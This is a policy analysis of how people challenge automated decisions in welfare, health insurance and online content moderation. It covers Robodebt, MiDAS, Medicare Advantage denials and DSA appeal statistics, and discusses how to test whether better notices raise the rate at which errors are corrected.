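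Many claimants think assessors get this test wrong. The interim report of the Timms Review, a government-commissioned review of PIP that disabled people help to lead, describes complaints that assessments often depend on whether someone can do a task at all. People who answered its call for evidence also said that officials overlooked medical evidence, and that the result could depend on a claimant's confidence, literacy and access to an adviser. These people chose to respond, so their accounts don't measure how common these problems are, but the accounts are consistent with the large share of appeals that claimants win on facts DWP already had.

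For those appeals, a better explanation of the score may not help much. The claimant needs someone else to review the file. A notice can help mainly by making that review easy to get and by including the fact that claimants win about two thirds of hearings, but that figure could mislead someone with a weak case.

An organisation could also use the reasons it loses appeals to improve its first decisions. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, points out that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) collated these reasons for Personal Independence Payment (PIP) but not for other benefits. DWP sends presenting officers to some hearings, but they give feedback locally, case by case. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* said that DWP had no plans to consolidate this feedback. The Timms Review's emerging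 recommendations (2026) included applying the lessons of appeals to the assessments.

### Robodebt and averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme was far more automated. From 2016, the welfare agency Centrelink used software to compare the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better figures, the software divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year and used the result to calculate a debt. Previously, an employee would have looked into the mismatch.

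Centrelink's first letters asked people to confirm or update their income information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found in 2017 that the letters didn't make it clear that Centrelink would average people's income if they didn't enter the details themselves. The letters also left out the number of the dedicated helpline. In practice, people had to prove that they didn't owe money by finding payslips or bank statements for jobs they had left years earlier, although the law required the government to prove that they did.

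This example uses invented figures and a simplified benefit to show how the error could arise. Priya gets A$500 a fortnight while she has no job. She can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces her benefit by 50 cents. She is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims the full amount. Then she finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming, so she has broken no rule and owes nothing.

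Her annual income is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. Divided by 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000, so the software treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits:

reduction per fortnight = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450

debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

Averaging can also work in someone's favour. A person who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 in benefits, but if her income is averaged to A$100 a fortnight, she loses nothing. The method is wrong for anyone whose income varies, including many people who move on and off benefits.

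The disclosures that Priya might receive differ greatly in how much they help.

| Disclosure | What Priya would see | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Annual income of A$26,000 | No, because the figure is right |
| Ranked reasons | Income from employment | No |
| Counterfactual explanation | No debt if she had earned A$2,600 that year | No |
| Derived figures | Earnings of A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had no job | Yes, at once |
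| Decision rule | Annual income divided by 26 | Yes, if she works out what that does to her |
| What-if query by fortnight | No debt when she enters her real earnings | Yes, and it proves that the error mattered |

The counterfactual is the worst of these because it is accurate and makes the debt look reasonable. Priya did earn far more than A$2,600. The most helpful disclosure lists the amount the software assumed for each of the 26 fortnights. She could probably dispute that list with one letter from her employer giving her start date.

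Some people won their appeals. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney set aside a debt because an average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and he decided further cases the same way. The scheme continued for more than two years after that first decision. Centrelink's parent department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn of the argument.

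The scheme stopped only after a court case. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. It then stopped using averaging as the sole evidence of a debt, and later agreed to refund or cancel debts on a large scale. The Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021 and put the number of people affected at more than 400,000. Most of them got relief without having to prove their own fortnightly income. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

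### MiDAS and the fraud questionnaires

In Michigan, the unemployment agency's software, MiDAS, made findings of fraud as well as calculating debts. From October 2013 it compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when they conflicted. If she didn't reply within ten days, or if the software classified her answers as unsatisfactory, it could issue a finding of fraud that no employee had checked. She then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

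*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US federal appeals court ruling, describes the process according to the claimants, whose account the court had to accept as true at that stage. The questionnaire asked people whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, but it didn't explain why the software had flagged them. The agency often posted it to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer needed benefits.

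An honest claimant could answer these questions by denying the fraud, but she couldn't send the right payslip without knowing which weeks were in dispute. If the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, she also needed to see the weekly figures, as Priya did. Many people first learned of the finding when the state took their tax refund, often after the 30 days for an appeal had passed.

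Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that year. It later rechecked the findings that nobody had appealed and overturned most of them. In figures released in August 2017, the agency judged 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by software alone to be wrong, compared with 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part.

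The gap suggests that employees caught some of the mistakes, though the software may have passed them different kinds of cases. Even 44 percent is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. These people had not appealed, so the reversals depended on the agency reviewing the cases again, not on the information in their notices or how well they argued. If the agency had waited for each person to find grounds and file a challenge, most of the findings would probably still stand.

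### Medicare Advantage: many denials, few appeals

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. About 33 million of them are covered by Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These insurers often require doctors to get their approval, called prior authorization, before providing an expensive treatment.

Nobody has published how automated these decisions are. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, notes that insurers use AI to review requests. Patients' families are suing UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. The official data doesn't separate denials that involved AI from other denials, so it can't show whether either kind is easier to reverse.

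In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent of the total, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those they reconsidered:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

About 9.3 percent of all denials, roughly 380,000, were reversed, which left about 3.7 million in place. Many of those were no doubt correct, but if a fifth were wrong, there would be nearly twice as many uncorrected mistakes as reversals.

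KFF also reports figures for traditional Medicare, the government-run program, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Programme or service | Denials appealed | Appeals that won | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
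| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Traditional Medicare: non-emergency ambulances | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Traditional Medicare: hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Traditional Medicare: equipment such as power wheelchairs | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Appeals over equipment were more than twice as likely to succeed as appeals over ambulances. But a denied ambulance request was about five times as likely to be reversed, because people appealed those denials far more often. People may have appealed equipment denials only when they had an excellent case. Many others with an excellent case may also not have appealed.

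The data doesn't record why insurers reversed their decisions. KFF offers two explanations for the high reversal rate. Either insurers should have approved the requests in the first place, or the first requests lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If the first is right, the patient mainly needs someone else to review the request, as in the PIP appeals decided on the same facts. If the second is right, the doctor wins by adding something, so it would help her to know exactly what was missing. A doctor told only that a treatment is "not medically necessary" doesn't know what to add, but one told "We have no record that the patient tried physiotherapy for six weeks" knows which notes to send, and can see at once if the insurer has lost notes she already sent.

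The insurers' results vary enough that each explanation is probably true for some insurers. Centene denied 12.3 percent of requests, while Elevance denied only 4.2 percent, and Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the denials that people appealed. Such a high reversal rate makes it hard to believe that Centene's reviewers were right to deny so many requests, unless the doctors submitting them were unusually careless with paperwork.

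Better evidence may come soon. Since January 2026, a 2024 federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to give doctors a specific reason for each denial, so figures for 2026 could show whether appeals or reversals rose. The government is also piloting more detailed reporting by plan and service. In six states, it has begun testing AI and similar technology for prior authorization in traditional Medicare, and it will at least be clear which requests went through the new process.

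### Representatives, hearings and who reviews

Moira might do better with a representative who knows the regulations. In *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (1989), Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn estimated that having a representative raised a claimant's chance of winning a British social security appeal from 30 to 48 percent. They adjusted for other differences between the cases, but advisers may still have chosen cases that were stronger in ways the records didn't show.

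Greiner and Pattanayak avoided that problem in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012) by randomly choosing which people with an unemployment benefit appeal in Massachusetts would be offered help from Harvard law students. The offer had no significant effect on who won, and it delayed the cases. This suggests that part of the gap in success rates between people with and without representatives in older studies came from which cases the advisers took. It doesn't show that representatives are useless, especially for someone facing an obscure formula, because roughly three quarters of claimants won in both groups, which left limited room for improvement, and some people without the offer found another representative.

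An adviser could help more people by getting them to appeal, or by spotting the relevant fact before the first decision. According to Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026), the final Timms report in November 2026 recommended that an independent person, such as someone at a charity, help people with PIP applications. It also recommended an online system for uploading medical evidence. If the official making the first decision has the evidence, the claimant may not need to go to a tribunal.

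A hearing lets people add information that no form asked for. Oral evidence was the main recorded reason for 11,800 successful PIP appeals in the first nine months of 2023, compared with about 300 for new documents. Hearings probably matter most for decisions that depend on how somebody lives, such as whether pain stops her from cooking twice in a day. Priya wouldn't need a hearing if Centrelink accepted her employer's letter, and Aisha's car loan is also on record. Aisha's rent history falls in between, since she might have to explain why eight years of it should count.

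The reviewer's independence also matters, but it isn't always necessary for a reversal. Medicare Advantage appeals go first to the insurer that issued the denial, and insurers reverse four out of five. Cases they refuse to reverse go on to an independent reviewer. In the UK, DWP concedes many cases only after the claimant has appealed to the tribunal, even though it has already reconsidered the decision once. New evidence explains some of these concessions, but DWP may also be reluctant to defend a weak decision in front of a judge.

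Independent review doesn't fix a faulty method if each ruling applies to only one person. Carney was independent of Centrelink and correctly identified the fault in its method, but each decision cancelled one person's debt while the software kept producing others. A reviewer who finds a fault in a formula needs some way to have the organisation recheck everyone the fault affected.

*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review over Algorithmic Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) found that people generally want a human reviewer, but that preference doesn't show which reviewer corrects more mistakes. Rerunning the calculation with the right fortnightly figures would fix an error like Priya's more quickly and reliably than a person's judgement would. For Moira, a rerun would produce the same 6 points until somebody listened to her and changed what the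 file recorded about her cooking.

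## What gets content moderation decisions reversed

Online platforms receive far more challenges than welfare agencies or health insurers do. By February 2026, users in the EU had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30 percent of them, according to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

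In most cases, software flags a post because it closely matches something the platform has already banned, or because a model estimates that it probably breaks a rule. The platform then removes the post, either automatically or after an employee reviews it, and notifies the person who posted it. She can ask for another review in the app and, if she loses, may be able to go to an outside body. Software often makes the first decision alone. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

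### Why knowing the post isn't enough

Unlike Aisha, who couldn't see the bank's record of her debts, a person whose post disappears normally knows what it contained, so a wrong entry in a file is rarely the problem. But that person may not know which passage broke which rule, how the platform interprets that rule, or whether software or an employee made the decision.

In an invented example, Tomas posts a long preview of a football match with a photo of fans holding flares. One sentence reads "we're going to murder them on Saturday". The platform removes the post for "violence". Tomas assumes the flares were the problem and appeals by explaining that the photo came from a newspaper. If the notice had quoted the sentence, he could have pointed out that it was about football.

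The exceptions to a rule can also decide a case. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) describes a Facebook comment that adapted a cartoon about choosing between two buttons. The user put a Turkish flag over the character's face and labelled the buttons with two contradictory claims, one denying the Armenian genocide and the other justifying it. Meta removed the comment as hate speech, but the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review some of its decisions, overturned the removal. A majority found that the comment fell under an exception for content that condemns hatred or raises awareness of it. A user who didn't know about that exception might have appealed to free speech in general, a much weaker argument.

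If software made the decision, Tomas can argue that nobody has considered the context. But if the software matched his photo to a banned image, he has to show that the image shouldn't be banned, and explaining the sentence won't help. The Verge Today reports that Meta once added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a list of banned images. Of the 215 people who appealed the removal of their copies, 98 percent won, but Meta kept it on the list until the Oversight Board took up the case. As with Robodebt, people kept winning individual appeals while the software repeated the mistake.

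The reviewer normally has the post too, which makes these cases easier than those about Aisha's rent or Moira's cooking. Even if Tomas writes only "please look again", a careful reviewer can see that he was talking about football. A detailed notice probably matters more when the answer depends on something outside the post, such as the local meaning of a word or an old joke between friends.

### What platforms have to tell people in the EU

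The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to give people a statement of reasons when it restricts their content. Under Article 17, reproduced in part in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must disclose, where applicable, whether it used automated means to detect the post or to decide what to do with it. If the platform thinks the post broke its own rules, it must identify the rule and explain why it thinks so.

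This wording doesn't expressly require the platform to point to a passage. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* page reproduces a notice from TikTok about a video posted in May 2026. TikTok cited a rule that covers, among other things, hoaxes, misleading AI-generated content and harmful conspiracy theories, and said it had detected the violation "using automated measures". With only that text, the uploader would have to guess which kind of misinformation TikTok meant and where in the video it was.

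Some people get no notice when their content is removed. According to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025), Facebook removed over 790 million pieces of content worldwide in the first quarter of 2025 for which it was supposed to notify the user. It successfully notified users of just over 90 percent of these removals, up from about 81 percent a year earlier, but that still left tens of millions of removals without a successful notice. The figures exclude categories such as spam and phishing, for which Meta may not send notices.

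EU regulators have also objected to the appeal process itself. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions broke the DSA (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Meta then offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to make them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). One change lets users reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, which helps people who want a post removed but not those who want their own post restored. Ströbele Romero (2026) objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") that unjustified account suspensions remain an unsolved problem.

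### From removal to restoration on Facebook

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives enough figures to follow removals in the EU from January to June 2025. Facebook removed 23,800,120 pieces of ordinary content, meaning content other than advertising and Marketplace listings, and software handled 81 percent of the removals. Users filed 2,253,559 complaints, and Facebook restored 786,034 items after a complaint:

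filing rate = 2,253,559 ÷ 23,800,120 = 9.5%

reversal rate = 786,034 ÷ 2,253,559 = 34.9%

share of removals restored = 0.095 × 0.349 = 3.3%

These rates are approximate, because some complaints concerned removals from before January. Spam also affects them a good deal, because it made up 46 percent of removals and people rarely challenged those. Without spam, the filing rate was 14.5 percent, and Facebook restored 5.3 percent of what it removed.

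The results varied widely from rule to rule:

| Rule | Removals by software | Removals challenged | Challenges that won | Removals restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 23.8% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Restricted goods and services | 71% | 13.3% | 39% | 5.2% |
| Spam | 99% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |
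| Violence and incitement | 11% | 17.6% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
| All removals, including other rules | 81% | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

People won 55 percent of challenges about nudity but only 12 percent of those about hateful conduct. This gap fits the idea that people win more easily when a reviewer only needs to look at the post again. A reviewer can often tell from a photo alone whether it breaks a nudity rule, but may need to know who made a remark and why to judge whether it is hateful. But the gap could also arise because software made nearly all the nudity removals, so an appeal may have been the first time a person saw the photo, whereas employees had a part in about half of the hateful conduct removals. Many people who post hateful remarks may also appeal without a good case. Meta doesn't split complaints by whether software or an employee removed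 the post, so its figures don't show how much each explanation matters.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish how many automated removals it made under each rule and what proportion it reversed after human review. In its May 2022 update, Meta (2022) wrote that this was difficult because many decisions combine automated and manual input, and that it aimed to finish by the end of 2023. The 2025 report gives the number of automated removals for each rule but not the reversals.

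It does include an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram combined, the share of all automated actions that Meta later reversed. This is not a user's chance of winning an appeal, because most of the people it covers never appealed. If 10 percent of people appealed and 41 percent of them won, the overturn rate would be 4.1 percent. For ordinary Facebook content, Meta breaks the rate down by language, from 5.9 percent for Slovenian to 24.7 percent for Maltese. Every language is above 4.1 percent, so the overall figure must include a lot of material that the language figures leave out.

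People could misread TikTok's numbers in the same way. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's analysis of the platforms' own reports, reports that TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 percent of the complaints it decided in the same six months. Both figures can be true if few people complain. But if TikTok counts every removal that isn't reversed as correct, the 97.6 percent includes mistakes that nobody challenged.

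Facebook's correction rate is unknown for the same reason. Assuming every restoration was right, Facebook corrected about a third of its mistakes if 10 percent of its removals were wrong, and about two thirds if 5 percent were wrong.

Appealing can also carry risk. After a warning, the DSA lets a platform temporarily stop processing complaints from someone who frequently files clearly baseless ones. Maynard counts about 1.5 million suspensions for baseless complaints at YouTube in the second half of 2025. A notice that encourages everyone to appeal should mention this risk.

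### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Under the DSA, a user can also take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The Centre checks whether a platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to comply with the decision. Users pay nothing to submit a dispute.

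Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision, which favours the user without anyone judging the case. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026 and separates default decisions from decisions on the merits. The figures for default decisions in each type of dispute are rounded or worked out from the totals.

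| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of their content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Someone else's content that the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Counting defaults as wins would raise the overall success rate from 59 to 88 percent. This makes other figures on outside review hard to interpret. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5 percent of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, but that total doesn't separate out defaults, so it doesn't show how often independent reviewers disagreed with platforms.

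The 52 percent figure is more useful for removed posts, but it comes from unusually persistent people, since users submitted only one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 or so internal complaints that platforms decided. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a higher, more recent overturn rate of about three quarters for October 2025 to September 2026, but this also includes disputes over content that platforms left up.

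In two cases that users won on the merits, the decision depended on comparing the post with the exact rule. A Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The centre found that both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required, and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so about three months after the complaint. In the other case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring it and removing the strike from the account. TikTok agreed.

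Account suspensions are harder to contest because the reviewer may never see the post. The centre asks platforms for the last item that supposedly broke the rules, but they often reply that they can't find it or send something of little use, such as the user's profile description. The user may have lost access to the post along with the account. If the suspension notice included a copy, the user could send that to the reviewer. Without a copy, the user may win by default but still not get the account back, and the centre doesn't consistently learn whether platforms carry out its decisions.

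### What the Oversight Board asked for and what Meta tested

US law largely shields platforms from lawsuits over moderation, so the Oversight Board matters most to users who can't rely on the DSA. The Board can order Meta to restore a post, but its advice on what Meta should tell users isn't binding. It has repeatedly asked Meta to tell users which specific rule they broke. In a case about a post on Armenians in Azerbaijan, the Board noted that Meta had told the user the post was hate speech, but not that it was removed for a slur targeting national origin.

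Meta's software identifies a broad policy, such as bullying, more reliably than the exact rule within it. In its March 2022 update, Meta (2022) therefore made the reasonable objection that more specific notices could be wrong or confusing. A wrong explanation could be worse than a vague one if it leads Tomas to defend the flares. The notice could still quote the sentence that triggered the software, if the software can identify it, or mark the exact rule as uncertain.

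The policy cited against a user can be the wrong one, even when it is broad. Meta found that the violation type changed in a small percentage of appeals, for example from violence to dangerous organisations. The Board wanted those users to be able to appeal again because they had argued against the wrong rule. Meta declined because this would have required redesigning its review systems.

The Board also asked Meta to tell people when automation removed their post. From September to November 2021, Meta tested this by telling a small group of users whether software or a person had made the decision. It measured whether they thought the process was fair, how many appealed and how many broke the rules again. Meta's update gives no results from the test, but the company decided to introduce the messages more widely. In a later assessment, the Board recorded that Meta had reported doing so without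 publishing information to demonstrate it.

None of those measures counts reversals, and Meta may interpret them differently from a user whose post was wrongly removed. Engadget's *Facebook is notifying some users whose posts were removed by automation* reports that when Meta announced the test, it planned to watch for "a potential rise in recidivism and appeals rates". Meta listed more appeals alongside more rule-breaking as a possible side effect. But if many removals are wrong, more appeals could be a sign that the notice works.

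Meta's other tests have similar limits. In 2022 it reported that two experiments with more specific messages about hate speech and bullying had "improved the efficacy" of those messages, but it gave no figures and didn't define efficacy. According to Social Media Today, Meta has also said that explaining removals prevents repeat violations better than quickly restricting people's ability to post. Preventing repeats is a sensible aim when the removal was right, but after a wrong removal it may just mean that Tomas stops using harmless figures of speech.

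In 2026, the Board reviewed Meta's ban of an Instagram account with 70,000 followers for threatening a journalist. It agreed with the ban but had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans* reports that the Board wanted banned users to learn which rule they had broken and to see a clear history of earlier penalties. That history would help users whose bans are based on several strikes, because getting one removed might save the account. The Board also urged Meta to disclose when AI was involved, according to LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*.

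### Whether better notices lead to more reversals

None of these figures shows how the contents of a notice affected how often people won. Comparing platforms doesn't show this either. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6 percent of complaints and TikTok in 46.2 percent, although Article 17 applies to both. The difference may come from their notices, but it may also come from the accuracy of their first decisions, the strictness of their reviewers or what they count as a complaint.

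The European Commission's public database lets anyone search the text of platforms' statements of reasons. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database's fields follow Article 17, which covers the notice but not the result of a later appeal. Platforms have both the notices and the appeal results, so they could compare reversal rates for notices that quote a passage with those for notices that name only a policy.

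The closest published evidence comes from Meta, which experimented with letting people add context to their appeals and found that structured feedback "may improve the accuracy of appeals review". Meta launched a feature for adding context on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November. Users of the two platforms filed more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024, so even a small improvement in accuracy would affect many people. If context helps, a notice that identifies the sentence Tomas needs to explain should help too, but Meta hasn't published a test of that.

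## Testing whether a notice raises the correction rate

A notice that makes it easier to file a challenge also changes who files. So even if Meta published a reversal rate for each version of its notices, the version with the lower rate could be the better one. Suppose Aisha's bank sends its old refusal letter to 100,000 people and a new one to 100,000 similar people.

| | Old notice | New notice |
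|---|---|---|
| People refused | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People who file a challenge | 4,000 (4%) | 8,000 (8%) |
| Challenges that succeed | 2,400 (60%) | 3,600 (45%) |
| Reversals as a share of all refusals | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The new letter got 1,200 more people their loans, even though the reversal rate fell from 60 to 45 percent. A manager who watched only that rate might bring back the old letter. If the 4,000 people who would have filed anyway did as well as before, the other 4,000 won 30 percent of the time. Without the new letter, those other 4,000 would not have filed, so none of them would have won.

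### What appeal statistics leave out

People with strong cases are probably more likely to file. Someone with a letter from the car lender will write to the bank whatever the notice looks like, but someone who only suspects a mistake may need encouragement. A better notice prompts more people with only a suspicion to file, which tends to lower the reversal rate. But the rate may barely fall, as in Dallas, where the extra property tax appeals succeeded almost as often as the rest.

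Organisations can also lower the share of hearings that claimants win by conceding cases they expect to lose. Suppose 1,000 people appeal to a tribunal and 600 of them deserve to win. If the tribunal hears every case and decides correctly, claimants win 60 percent of hearings. If the agency concedes 400 of the good cases beforehand, the tribunal hears the other 600 and claimants win only 200, or 33 percent. The same 600 people get their money either way. A notice that helped people send convincing evidence early could therefore reduce the share of hearings that claimants win.

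Legal scholars have studied this problem since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model of which disputes go to trial. In the model, both sides estimate the claimant's chance of winning, and they settle unless the claimant's estimate is higher than the defendant's by enough to justify the cost of a trial. If 10,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides 3,000 more than settling, the gap has to be more than 30 percentage points. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, show why this makes close cases more likely to go to trial. In a close case, a modest disagreement about the facts might lead the claimant to estimate a 50 percent chance and the defendant 16 percent, so they go to trial. In a very weak case, the same disagreement produces estimates of about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, so they settle.

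Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, claimants would win about half of trials. According to Klerman and Lee, research only modestly supports that prediction but largely confirms that the cases that reach trial are not a random sample. They also reject the view that win rates are uninformative. If a tribunal overturns two thirds of an agency's decisions, that is still a good reason to look into the agency, but it doesn't show which notice works best.

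Success rates based only on finished cases are also distorted, because they leave out claimants still waiting for a result. In Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases, whose success rates almost certainly reflect selection, 17 of the 28 claimants without access to evidence were still waiting, compared with 31 of the 140 with access.

### Ratings of fairness

In several earlier experiments on loan refusals, people were asked whether a notice seemed fair. This is much cheaper than following their challenges for months.

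Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, showed 397 people home loan refusals and varied how much information each person got. The first group learned only that the lender had refused the loan. The second saw the factors that an automated system had used, the third also saw them ranked by importance, and the fourth also got three counterfactual explanations. Participants rated how adequate the information was (informational fairness) and how trustworthy the system seemed. On a scale from 1 to 5, average informational fairness rose from 2.71 in the first group to 3.68 in the fourth, and trustworthiness rose from 3.01 to 3.51.

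These ratings don't show whether anyone would have caught a wrong refusal. One result suggests that an explanation can make a possible ground for a challenge seem harmless. Many participants objected to the system's use of gender, but many felt better about it when the ranking showed that gender was the least important factor. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people can spot a bad system. They suggest comparing a trustworthy system with an untrustworthy one, since a good explanation of the second should lower people's trust.

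In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people judged how a bank had refused a loan to a fictional applicant called Kim. Versions of the scenario differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases the algorithm was unsure about, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and a right to appeal raised ratings of the procedure. Having an employee check uncertain cases had no detectable effect.

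Kim had one of two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and send new information, and the same system would reassess the application. In the other, a different person would make a new decision from the information Kim had already given. Participants rated the two appeals about equally, but the results could be very different for Aisha. The first would let her send the car lender's letter, while in the second her ratio would still be 52.5 percent if the reviewer had only the bank's file.

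How researchers collect ratings also affects the results. In *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues found that the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles side by side. When 325 people each saw one style or none, differences between the scenarios obscured the effect of the explanation. Aisha will receive only one letter, so a customer panel that ranks four drafts could exaggerate how much the choice matters to her.

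An organisation can still use ratings to find wording that confuses or frightens people. It shouldn't choose a notice based on its ratings, especially since participants in the British credit experiment were most satisfied with the format that helped them least.

### Auditing decisions that nobody challenged

A trial should start with an audit that includes unchallenged decisions, because an organisation can't tell which disclosure might reveal its mistakes until it knows what they are.

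US states already do this for unemployment benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that states draw random samples of denied claims, 150 for each of three types of denial. Investigators collect new information from claimants, employers and others, then decide whether the denial was right. The audit began in 2001 and was still running in December 2025, when the department sent states instructions for completing that year's samples. It covers denials whether or not they involve AI.

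The audit produces two error rates. One is the share of denials that were wrong. The other, the adjusted rate, leaves out wrong denials that the agency had already put right or was putting right, or that the claimant had overturned on appeal. Together they give something close to a correction rate:

share of wrong denials corrected = (error rate − adjusted rate) ÷ error rate

A U.S. Department of Labor sample report for a made-up state, "ZZ", gives an error rate of 12.01 percent and an adjusted rate of 11.00 percent for one type of denial. That state would have corrected 1.01 ÷ 12.01, or about 8 percent, of its mistakes. This isn't quite the correction rate defined at the start, because it includes errors the agency found itself and leaves out appeals that succeed after the audit.

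*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a guide to this data from a US workers' advocacy group, reports that between 9 and 19 percent of all denials were wrong over the previous ten years. It also shows why an audit should separate errors from wrong outcomes. In 2023, investigators found an error in 97 percent of California's denials for insufficient past earnings, but only 26 percent of those denials were wrong. Most of the errors concerned a required check of the person's more recent earnings, and people usually failed to qualify even with those earnings included.

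Georgia had a different problem. About 35 percent of its denials of this type were wrong, and incorrect wage records accounted for 98 percent of the errors, so it has good reason to test a notice that lists the wages on file. In California, showing which months the agency counted might be more useful, though many people who spotted that kind of error would still lose.

An audit can miss things as well. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, investigators completed about 98 percent of the denied cases in the 2024 samples, but they completed 56 percent of the earnings cases without interviewing the claimant. They also examine only the issue that led to the denial. If auditors of Aisha's bank relied on the bank's file, they could confirm the car loan but would not learn about her rent. They should ask applicants for documents, rerun the model on the corrected figures, and look for evidence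 the form had no room for.

A small audit can estimate how often the bank is wrong, but it estimates the causes of those errors less reliably. If auditors check 450 refusals and find 45 wrong, the error rate is 10 percent, plus or minus about 3 points. The share of those 45 that came from bad data could be off by 15 points. In the British experiment, the choice between a data table and ranked reasons depended on this share. To estimate the share to within 5 points, the bank would need about 384 wrong refusals, so it would have to audit around 3,840 refusals.

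### Versions of the notice and planted errors

Once the bank knows its common mistakes, it can write notices that might expose them. The two versions it compares should differ in only one disclosure. If the new letter adds a data table, a simpler form and a later deadline, and reversals go up, the bank won't know which change to keep.

The bank can test two changes at once by writing four letters: the current one, one with a data table, one with a simpler form, and one with both. Each letter goes to a quarter of recipients, so half get the table, half get the simpler form, and everyone is included in both comparisons. This is efficient if the two changes work independently. If the table helps only people who also get the simpler form, the bank will need a larger trial to detect that.

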